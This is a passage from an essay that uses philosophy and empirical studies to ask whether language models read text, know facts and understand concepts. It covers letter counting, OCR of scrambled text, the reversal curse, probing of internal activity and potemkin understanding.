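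Some experiments support this comparison. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports no meaningful counting results with ordinary tokens, but much better ones when the model received the letters separately and wrote out its reasoning. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Random strings break into smaller tokens, with about 1.9 letters each against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the random strings should have been harder. Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of them. In the same work, models that did not reason first gave the correct length of an English word 97.7% of the time when it was a single token and 46.2% when it took six or more. This gap is more striking but is weaker evidence,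 because words that take six tokens are also longer.

Other results fit the comparison less well. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models released in 2024 or earlier. On questions like the one about strawberry, they averaged 77%, and GPT-4o reached 89%. Accuracy in counting had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05) and a stronger one with how many times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more for questions about position. Models averaged only 32% at locating the last occurrence of a letter, and they tended to do worse when the token containing the letter was long. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) built each token's spelling into its embedding, and counting improved by 14.8%. The model still failed every time it was asked to spell a word backwards, usually by spelling it forwards.

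The most serious difficulty for the comparison is that a model's internal activity can indicate the right answer even when its output is wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models, of 2 to 9 billion weights, on how often a letter occurs in a word, and required an immediate answer. The correct answers were one, two and three equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. A simple classifier, or probe, was then trained to predict the correct count from the network's internal activity at the end of the word. For most layers, it was right more than 80% of the time on words not used to train it, including words the model had answered wrongly. Later layers then lowered the probability of the correct number and raised that of a stock answer such as "1".

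So at least in these models, information about letters was encoded but didn't reach the output, which is closer to covert reading than to bad eyesight. The parallel is imperfect, because Saffran's patients made the choices themselves, whereas here the researchers' probe made them, and a probe can extract information that the network never uses. But it is hard to maintain that information about the letters never reached these models.

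None of this is strong evidence about whether a model reads words, because counting a word's letters and recognising the word are separate skills, and either can be poor while the other is good. A patient with pure alexia who works letter by letter can usually count the r's in "strawberry", though he may need several seconds to find out what the word is. GPT-4o could use the word correctly in a recipe, but *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) found a significant failure rate when it counted r's across 7,790 words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) already treats the strawberry failure as a thing of the past. A model that reasons in writing can spell the word out, which turns the letters into tokens it can count.

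### Text in images

Software identifies the characters in typed text before the model processes it. With a photograph of a page, the model has to do this itself, by converting patches of the image into a form it can process alongside words. We can then ask how much of a good transcription comes from the page and how much from what the model has learned about the usual contents of pages.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes heavily compressed images of documents. They took 112 pages of English and replaced the words with random letters. In its most compressed mode, the model's precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to about 20% on random letters. In a mode that kept more visual detail, it fell from 98% to 62%. The model's errors included replacing "ayreadl" with the real word "already" and the scrambled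 word "eepetadr" with "expected". PaddleOCR, an older kind of system that recognises characters separately, lost only about 5 points and still scored almost 90%.

This is much like Wittgenstein's beginner, who guesses some words from the context. Wittgenstein thought that a continuous series of cases connects reciting from memory with spelling out every word, and the compression setting lets an engineer move a model along part of that series. People also pass over misprints without noticing, so it would be too strict to say that DeepSeek-OCR doesn't read ordinary pages. But if "it read the page" means that the marks on the page determined the words it produced, the claim has much better support at the detailed setting than at the compressed one. On a page of account numbers, where there is no context to guess from, using the compressed setting could lead to expensive mistakes.

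Recovering the words is no guarantee of using them. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same material as typed text and as images, across seven benchmarks. In one condition the model first transcribed the image and then received its own transcription as an ordinary typed question. These are three of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

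| Model | Typed text | Image only | Own transcription, then solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |

Qwen scored poorly on problems presented as images, even though it transcribed them well enough to solve nearly all of them afterwards. Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and found that models given an image often skipped the working and wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter than they did for typed text. The gap between image and text scores closed after the models were trained further on their own typed-text solutions, paired with the images. Qwen's low score therefore mostly measures a failure to use words that it could transcribe.

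That explanation doesn't cover every result. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the mathematics problems when it transcribed them first than when it worked directly from the images. On questions about Wikipedia pages, its accuracy fell from 97.5% with typed text to 71.7% with screenshots, and transcribing first did not help. On scientific papers, it did better with images than with text. Changing the font alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting was the hardest. Anyone who says that a model reads images of text should therefore specify what kind of image.

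### From the page or from training

A language model may answer a question about a document correctly without using the document. Wittgenstein asks his reader to say the numbers from 1 to 12, then to read them off the dial of a watch, and asks what made the second performance reading. An observer who only hears the numbers can't tell the two performances apart. She could test for the difference by swapping the 7 and the 8 on the dial, since someone reading it in order would then say 8 before 7.

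Researchers do the same to language models. Suppose a tester puts a page about the first Eddystone Lighthouse in model A's context, with the designer's name changed from Winstanley to an invented Thomas Hale. If A answers "Hale", the answer came from the page. An answer of "Winstanley" is harder to interpret, because A may have failed to process the page, or may have processed it correctly and still answered from its training. A historian who read the page would also say "Winstanley". To separate these possibilities, the tester can ask whom *the page* names as the designer. The correct answer is then "Hale", regardless of what the reader believes about who designed the lighthouse.

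Models given a single document mostly follow it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave the document's answer in at least 94% of cases, even when the certainty of their trained answer was high. The paper also cites earlier work on six models in which an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film director, led them to disregard a trained answer in more than 60% of cases. Since a passage can change an answer without bearing on it, a change alone is not enough to show reading; the answer has to change to what the passage says.

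Training can also interfere with how a model uses a text. On tasks in *Task Matters* (2025) that a model should answer from a supplied passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its training than when there was no conflict. Conflicting passages also hurt performance when the task called for trained knowledge. GPT-5.2 may have recovered the words of the implausible passages and still answered from its training. Even so, a user can't infer from its good answers about ordinary documents that it will correctly report a surprising one, such as a contract with an unusual clause, where she most needs it to rely on the text.

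Engineers cannot yet reliably tell by looking inside the network whether an answer came from the context or from trained knowledge. Researchers have identified attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, that seemed to favour one source or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which such heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the two sources. For now, changing the page is the better test. It works better on models than on people, because a tester can run the same model again with one name altered, while a person would remember the first version.

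Sometimes the page and A's memory would each be enough to produce the answer. If A says "Winstanley" with the true page, "Hale" with the altered page and "Winstanley" with no page at all, then it was following the true page, although it would have given the same answer without it. These three results show how the answer depended on each source, and it is hard to see what further fact someone would be asking about if they asked whether A *really* read the name or remembered it.

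### What "it has read the contract" claims

The user's remark about her contract can be false simply because some assistants search a long file and pass only a few extracts to the model, so the rest of the contract never enters its context. She can find this out from the developer, and until she does, she is merely ignorant of a fact.

Suppose the assistant received the whole text. Whether it picked out the marks depends on which marks she means. It received every token, but it does not receive ordinary typed text as separate letters. If she had uploaded a scan, the question would have a clear answer, which would depend on the print and the handwriting. Whether it recovered the words also has a clear answer, which she can find by asking it to reproduce a clause, changing a figure in the clause and asking again. An assistant that passes such tests throughout the document reads it in a sense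 close to Wittgenstein's, the difference being that it produces text where his reader produces speech.

Hanna would disagree, because he holds that reading is a conscious act of a living organism, which would make the remark false of any computer program. But we say that a man has read a page aloud even if he was thinking about something else and can't tell us what was on it. Hanna can reply that the man was still conscious. His requirement then depends on a general theory of the mind, which we can reject and still use "read" in the ordinary way.

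She probably wants to know whether the assistant grasped the contract and can apply it, as well as whether it recovered the words. Reading-comprehension benchmarks score parts of this, and she can test any particular use herself, such as working out the fee for a payment that is nine days late. But the ordinary meaning of "read" doesn't specify which uses a reader must manage. If the assistant summarises the clause on late fees correctly and then advises her to pay a fee that the clause forbids, it has certainly recovered the words. Whether it has read the contract in the fuller sense depends on whether it could make that mistake and still have understood the clause, and "understood" is at least as hard to apply here as "read".

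## Knowing a fact

For several years, researchers decided whether a language model knew a fact by giving it a sentence with a word missing. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned it into a sentence such as "Dante was born in ____". On their definition, the model knew the fact if it could predict the missing object. Many later studies adopted this definition, which was easy to apply.

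### Filling in the blank

In the test, each model ranked about 21,000 words by how likely they were to fill the gap, and it scored a point if the right word came first. The best model, BERT-large, scored 32.3% on facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%, so some of BERT's correct answers could have been guesses based on how common an answer was. BERT scored 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as countries and their capitals.

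Petroni and colleagues noticed that a model that failed with one wording of a sentence might succeed with another, so they took their scores to be a lower bound on what the models knew. That follows only if a model that succeeds with one wording knows the fact, even if it fails with others. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues collected 328 paraphrases for 38 relations and found that every model they tested was poor at giving the same answer to different wordings (*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, 2021).

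*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". If one correct completion is enough for knowledge, this model knows that Berlin is the capital, but by the same standard it also believes that Hamburg is. A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or words like "not", and that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording.

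Sentence-completion tests still have defenders. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) argues that ordinary questions also measure fluency and style, and that completing a fixed sentence isolates factual knowledge better. It uses a method that writes out the whole statement once for each candidate answer, for example "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran". It then adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens:

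log P(statement) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

The model passes if the true statement has the highest total. This removes some auxiliary demands but also changes what the test measures, because the model no longer has to find the answer among everything it might have said.

Wording seems to matter less for recent models. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, although they compared overall distributions of scores, so a model could still get particular facts right in one wording and wrong in another. Irrelevant context can also change answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence before each question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for instance, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They then measured how much the model's answers shifted:

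consistency = 1 − distance(answers to the plain question, answers with the added sentence)

Answers that shifted less were more often correct. On a set of short factual questions, correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones on the new consistency measure about 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking for agreement did almost as well, at 79%. On school statistics questions, the new measure's figure was only 60%. Consistency is therefore some evidence that a model has the right answer, but it isn't sufficient for knowledge, because a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

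### Five definitions from philosophy

Fierro and colleagues thought researchers had been choosing their requirements for knowledge by intuition. They took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and worked out what each would require of a language model. In all five, p is a statement such as "Platypuses are mammals", and a model believes p if it is much more confident of p than of the alternatives.

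| Knowing that p is | What a model would need | Llama-3 on "Platypuses are mammals" |
|---|---|---|
| true belief that fits with one's other beliefs | to believe p and all that follows from it, and nothing that implies p is false | doesn't know |
| justified true belief | to believe p and have a justification that people can inspect | knows |
| a basic state, which we can't define in terms of belief | to have p in a store of knowledge | no useful test |
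| true belief that comes from intellectual virtue | to believe p only because of an aim at the truth | no established test |
| true belief that leads to correct predictions | probably to believe p and the relevant things that follow from it | knows |

The definitions come from Crispin Sartwell, Robert Nozick, Timothy Williamson, Linda Zagzebski and J. L. Austin, in that order. Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It failed Sartwell's definition because it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which would mean that platypuses are not mammals. It passed Nozick's because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It passed Austin's because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and rarely leads to wrong predictions.

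The first definition is too strict as it stands. Under it, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, which nobody does. Sartwell required only that no belief stand entirely alone. The contradiction is not very damaging, since a zoology teacher might say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a rule with exceptions. The "store of knowledge" is a loose rendering of Williamson, whose claim that knowledge is basic doesn't imply that the mind or a model keeps it in a separate place. Fierro and colleagues themselves advise against using this definition if it only means that the model can state p.

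These definitions are hard to apply to model A, which usually fails the reversed question about the Eddystone Lighthouse. If Winstanley designed the first Eddystone Lighthouse, it follows that the lighthouse is one he designed, yet A often can't name it when given his name. But the platypus test mostly used yes-or-no questions, and A might well say "yes" if asked whether Winstanley designed the lighthouse. The definitions require a model to believe something but don't specify whether it must be able to volunteer the belief or only agree with it, so a researcher testing A has to decide that separately.

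The survey in the same work had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of computer scientists also agreed with it. Computer scientists were just as likely to agree with justified true belief, while philosophers were more divided about it. The groups differed most clearly over plain true belief, which 52% of computer scientists agreed with and 49% of philosophers disagreed with. Both groups tended to reject the idea that knowledge is a basic state. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

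Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists, so the percentages may not represent either profession. Differences in expertise could explain some of the disagreement about models, since the computer scientists reported a better understanding of language models and the philosophers a better understanding of epistemology. Some of those who said no may also share the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's objection that a bare language model only models which words follow which. But respondents also disagreed when they rated the definitions using a story about a human scientist who proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, so part of the disagreement is about the word "knows" and would remain if everyone agreed about how the models work.

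### The reversal curse

Petroni and colleagues asked only for the object of each fact, not its subject, so they could not tell whether a model that could state a fact in one direction could also state it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested both directions in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 further on sentences about them. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and 0% in the other. In the reverse direction, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

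They also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. For each correct pair, they then asked it for the child of the named parent. It named the child only 33% of the time, even though they gave it ten tries and counted one correct answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The gap could partly reflect training not to reveal information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

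Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation:

1. In training, the model processes "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" and has to predict *Abyssal Melodies*.
2. The optimisation procedure adjusts the weights so that the name leads more strongly to the title. The model's internal representation of Hawthorne may now contain information about his music.
3. The name has already gone by when the title appears, so nothing in this sentence trains the model to predict the name from the title.
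4. When someone later asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model starts from the title, and its representation of the title contains nothing about Hawthorne.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model whose weights form a grid. Training on facts in one direction fills in one block of the grid but leaves the block needed for the reverse questions at zero. Changing what the model is trained to predict also changes the result. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill blanks in the middle of a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

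This problem doesn't arise when the fact is in the prompt. If a user writes that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* and then asks who composed it, the network can match the title in the question to the title in the earlier sentence and pick up the name beside it. It doesn't need a stored link from title to name. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse facts in its context, so its failure to reverse facts from training isn't due to a failure to grasp that if A is B, then B is A.

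A reversed question is also a fair test only if it uses the correct inverse relation and has only one right answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid way to reverse "A is B". Someone who learns that Socrates was a philosopher hasn't learned that a philosopher is always Socrates. The correct inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of". The Tom Cruise question is fair because he is his mother's only son.

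Recent models do much better than GPT-4 did. On the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used, GPT-5's gap was only 9 points. But newer models may still learn facts in one direction and do well on these, because a well-known fact probably appears in the training texts in both orders, even if its Wikipedia article gives only one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain why more text alone won't remove the problem. In any collection of text, a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so even trillions of words leave many facts in one order only. As a remedy, they trained models on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

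When researchers control the direction in which facts appear in training, models again fail to reverse them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on made-up facts. They gave many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and gave others in one direction only. With ordinary next-token training, the models scored near 0% on the reverse of the one-direction facts. Hiding some words and training the model to restore them raised Gemma-3 4B's scores to 17% on one set of facts and 45% on another. When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it, the scores went back to 0%.

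They then examined whether the improved models had stored each fact once, in a form that served both directions. The models seem instead to have stored two separate entries. The internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. In BERT, the classifier confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same subject. A more complicated link between the two entries remains possible, and the models were small.

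Suppose that engineers gave model A the missing entry, and its score on the reversed question rose to 98%. A teacher who saw A's answers would say that it knew the fact. It would be odd for her to change her mind because A stored the two directions separately, since she has never asked how her pupils' brains store facts. If knowing a fact required storing it as a single entry, we couldn't say whether anybody knows who designed a lighthouse until neuroscientists found out how brains store such facts. This suggests that whether a model knows a fact depends on the two abilities, however it achieves them, but it doesn't show that knowing requires both.

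We can describe GPT-4's result in ordinary English without any puzzle by saying that it knew who Tom Cruise's mother was but didn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. We can describe people similarly. Before mobile phones, someone might know a friend's number by heart and yet fail to say whose it was when he saw it written down. But both halves of the description of GPT-4 concern one fact, that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, and the description leaves open whether GPT-4 knew that fact. We seldom need to settle this question about people, because they rarely fail so completely in one direction. Berglund and colleagues mention that people find it harder to recite a sequence backwards, but know of no human effect as stark as the one they found.

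### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. In their definitions, a model gets a question right if more than half of its gradable answers are correct, and then

- it encodes a fact if it gets *some* question right when the prompt includes the original passage leading up to the answer
- it knows a fact if it gets *every* question right in a set of four, two direct and two reversed, without the passage.

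The test for encoding is close to the one Petroni and colleagues used for knowledge in 2019. By these definitions, A presumably encodes the lighthouse fact, but it doesn't know the fact because it gets only 30% on the reversed question. Its 55% on the two-step question doesn't affect either result. Someone who wanted a specially designed concept of model knowledge could start with these definitions, but they don't show that "knows" ordinarily requires success in both directions.

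GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

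Written reasoning helped the models recover some of these facts. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. If reasoning mostly let a model work out answers from other facts, we would expect a smaller difference, since these questions need no long deduction. Calderon and colleagues accept that deduction could explain part of the difference. Still, their result somewhat supports saying that A already has the lighthouse fact when it can answer the reversed question after a page of reasoning.

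Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, go further and look for knowledge that doesn't show in a model's output at all. They collect many possible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and give the model a score:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The scores can come from outside the model, for instance from the probability that it would produce each answer, or from inside, from a probe trained on the network's internal activity. One test question is which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none, and its probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above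 all the incorrect ones, so K was 1.

The probe's average score was 40% higher than the best outside method's across three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues say that in these cases the model knows the answer perfectly.

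It is surprising to say that a model knows the answer to a question it got wrong 1,000 times. The probe learned from other questions, so it can't have memorised these answers. But the researchers trained it on answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and, like the probe for counting letters, it may rely on patterns that the model never uses. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each candidate answer was correct. This worked better than the other methods that used only the models' outputs, though less well than the probe. A model has a better claim to know an answer if it can recognise it when someone offers it than if only a probe can extract it.

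### Recall, recognition and guessing in people

People also recognise far more than they can recall. In 1975 the psychologist Harry Bahrick and his colleagues tested how well Americans remembered their school classmates. More than thirty years after leaving school, people could pick a classmate's face out of a set of photographs about nine times in ten, but they could list only a small share of their classmates' names from memory. A name on the tip of the tongue is a more familiar case. When someone says "I know this" and recalls the name a minute later, we accept that he knew it during that minute.

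So knowing a fact doesn't require being able to state it at any given moment. Ordinary usage is less clear about someone who could never have come up with a name but would choose it from a list of four. A quizmaster would say he didn't know the answer, though a friend might say he did. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested can choose the right answer to a reversed question from a list. If A can too, whether it knows the fact in both directions depends partly on whether the quizmaster or the friend is right, and no obvious rule in the way people use "knows" decides between them.

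In *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford described a French Canadian, Jean, who insists he knows no English history but is persuaded by a friend to answer some questions about it. He gets several wrong, but he gives the right year, 1603, for the death of Elizabeth I. Jean thinks he is guessing, but he learned such dates years ago and has forgotten that he did. Radford argued that Jean knows when Elizabeth died, although he isn't sure of it and doesn't even believe it.

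If Radford is right, one can know something without being confident about it or aware of knowing it. That would count against four of the five definitions in the table above, because they require belief. It would also mean that a model could know something even if it says that it doesn't know or is only guessing. The philosopher David Armstrong replied that Jean does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603 but doesn't realise that he believes it. Others may say that Jean doesn't know the date until he finds out that he was right for a good reason. In 2013, Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel gave ordinary speakers a similar story about a student who has studied the date but panics in the exam and thinks she is guessing. Most of them said that she knew the date, but fewer than half said that she believed it.

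It seems to matter a great deal that Jean had learned the date. If he had never heard of Elizabeth I and had picked 1603 at random, nobody would say that he knew it. Since a correct answer can be a lucky one, we have reason to care about what a model has stored as well as what it outputs. But Jean does say "1603", whereas Gemma never produced the answer about the Volvo, so his case gives little support to the claim that Gemma knew it.

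### Mrs T

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich describes a woman he knew as a child, Mrs T. She was young when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die.

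Most people would say that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated, and Stich agreed. It seems at least as clear that she no longer knew it. Yet she would pass the sentence-completion test, and she might well have answered paraphrases correctly too. If she had answered "McKinley" when asked which president was assassinated in 1901, she could even have met Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowledge. So knowing that McKinley was assassinated takes more than producing the right words in both directions. A person must also be able to draw at least some of the obvious conclusions, such as that he is dead.

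Mrs T's case doesn't show how many related facts someone must grasp to know that McKinley was assassinated. Plenty of people know that he was without knowing where it happened or who did it. Stich emphasised that Mrs T lost her memory gradually, and that there was no particular moment when she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. She must have been a borderline case for some of that time.

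Model A is not much like Mrs T, provided it can answer questions about what a lighthouse is and what designing one involves. Its 55% on the two-step question measures how often it combines the fact that Winstanley designed the lighthouse with the separate fact that he came from Essex. Someone could understand the first fact without knowing the second. Model A has both facts but often fails to combine them. We would think a person who did that was slow or distracted, but we would probably still say he knew who designed the lighthouse.

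## Understanding a concept

A teacher can test whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking her to define one, write one, or pick out the haikus from a set of poems. Most teachers would accept a good definition and an example or two. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is reasonable with pupils but may not be with language models. They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept in this sense, while the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 is not.

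### Keystones and potemkins

The argument starts from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone might believe that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, when the usual rule is seven. She will then give a wrong definition, and the haikus she writes will all be wrong in the same way. People misunderstand the haiku in only a few of the endless possible ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out the misunderstandings people have.

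Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, which contains f\* and the human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which this holds:

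if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So only a person with the correct interpretation gets everything in S right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in S right but its interpretation is not f\*, and each string it gets wrong is a potemkin. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.)

In this invented example, people can misunderstand the haiku in only two ways:

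| String | Correct rule | Person who believes 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three short lines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A poem with lines of 4, 7 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The definition is a keystone by itself because both mistaken people reject it. The 5-7-5 poem is not, because the person who accepts any three short lines gets it right. The model gets the definition right and then accepts the 4-7-5 poem, which is a potemkin. Similarly, GPT-4o defined the haiku correctly but failed to complete a poem whose first line needed four more syllables before the word "man".

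If models could misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do, a keystone set would work for them too. A single potemkin shows that the set doesn't work for models, but experiments are needed to find out how often they produce potemkins.

### The test of 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task:

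- classifying, which meant deciding whether an example was a true instance of the concept
- generating, which meant writing an instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity"
- editing, which meant changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classifying, where guessing gets half the answers right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share so that guessing would score 1. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The classifying rate means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The conference version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates average 0.55 there too.

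The results differed a great deal between subjects. These are the shares of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling undone:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The 71% for generating games is the most striking figure, but some of those tasks required much more than understanding the concept. One was to invent a game in which a player takes the first action with a stated probability at equilibrium. This requires working out payoffs for the *other* player that produce that probability, and someone who understands such equilibria could easily get the algebra wrong. One constraint was impossible as worded, because it required a symmetric game in which no number appears twice among the two players' payoffs. In a symmetric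 game, each player's payoffs mirror the other's, so every number appears at least twice. This constraint can explain only a few of the failures, since symmetric games were one of nine concepts.

The psychological biases raise a different doubt. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each poster showed a given bias, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. In one post, a young man worries about a girlfriend who hides her phone. Sensible readers could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people's motives are selfish.

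Several literary techniques depend on sound, including the haiku, the slant rhyme and the anapest (two unstressed syllables and a stressed one). A model receives tokens, which don't directly show how a word sounds or is spelled. Someone deaf from birth can understand what a rhyme is and still misjudge which words rhyme. But a lack of information about sound can't explain errors about analogies or paradoxes, or the 21% of game theory examples that the models misclassified. There is good evidence that these models applied concepts less well than they defined them, even if the exact rates depend on the choice of tasks.

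### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might apply a concept wrongly because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, or because it follows no single rule. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write true and false instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether that was an instance of the concept. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o, under 2% for o3-mini and 11% on average (the published scores are double these rates).

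This is a problem for the formalism as well as for the models. An interpretation is a function, so it assigns each string one verdict. If a model offers a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then denies that they are one, its answers don't come from a single interpretation, correct or incorrect. It is doubtful that GPT-4o has any f to compare with f\*, though the assumption that there is one looks much safer for o3-mini.

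They also built an automated test that needs no human labels after the first step:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the test continues if it is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers each of them.
3. The model also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer.
4. In separate queries, the same model grades the answers, and each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin.

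In one case, Claude had correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it. Across the nine models, about 31% of the grades were unexpected. This gives an average rate of 0.62, doubled as before so that guessing would score 1.

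Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound. If a model grading its own answer rejects a wrong one, it misunderstood when it answered, and if it rejects a right one, it misunderstood when it graded. The rate leaves out cases in which the model makes the same mistake twice. But this reasoning assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A student who finds a slip in her own arithmetic disagrees with her earlier answer because she understands the problem. A model may also write a "subtly wrong" version that is actually correct. So 31% measures how often models disagreed with themselves, and it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if slips and faulty questions were rare.

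The two measures also rank models differently. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3 on the first test (2% against 7%) but more on the automated one (25% against 19%). *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes this pattern but finds no explanation for it.

### Wrong answers and the lack of understanding

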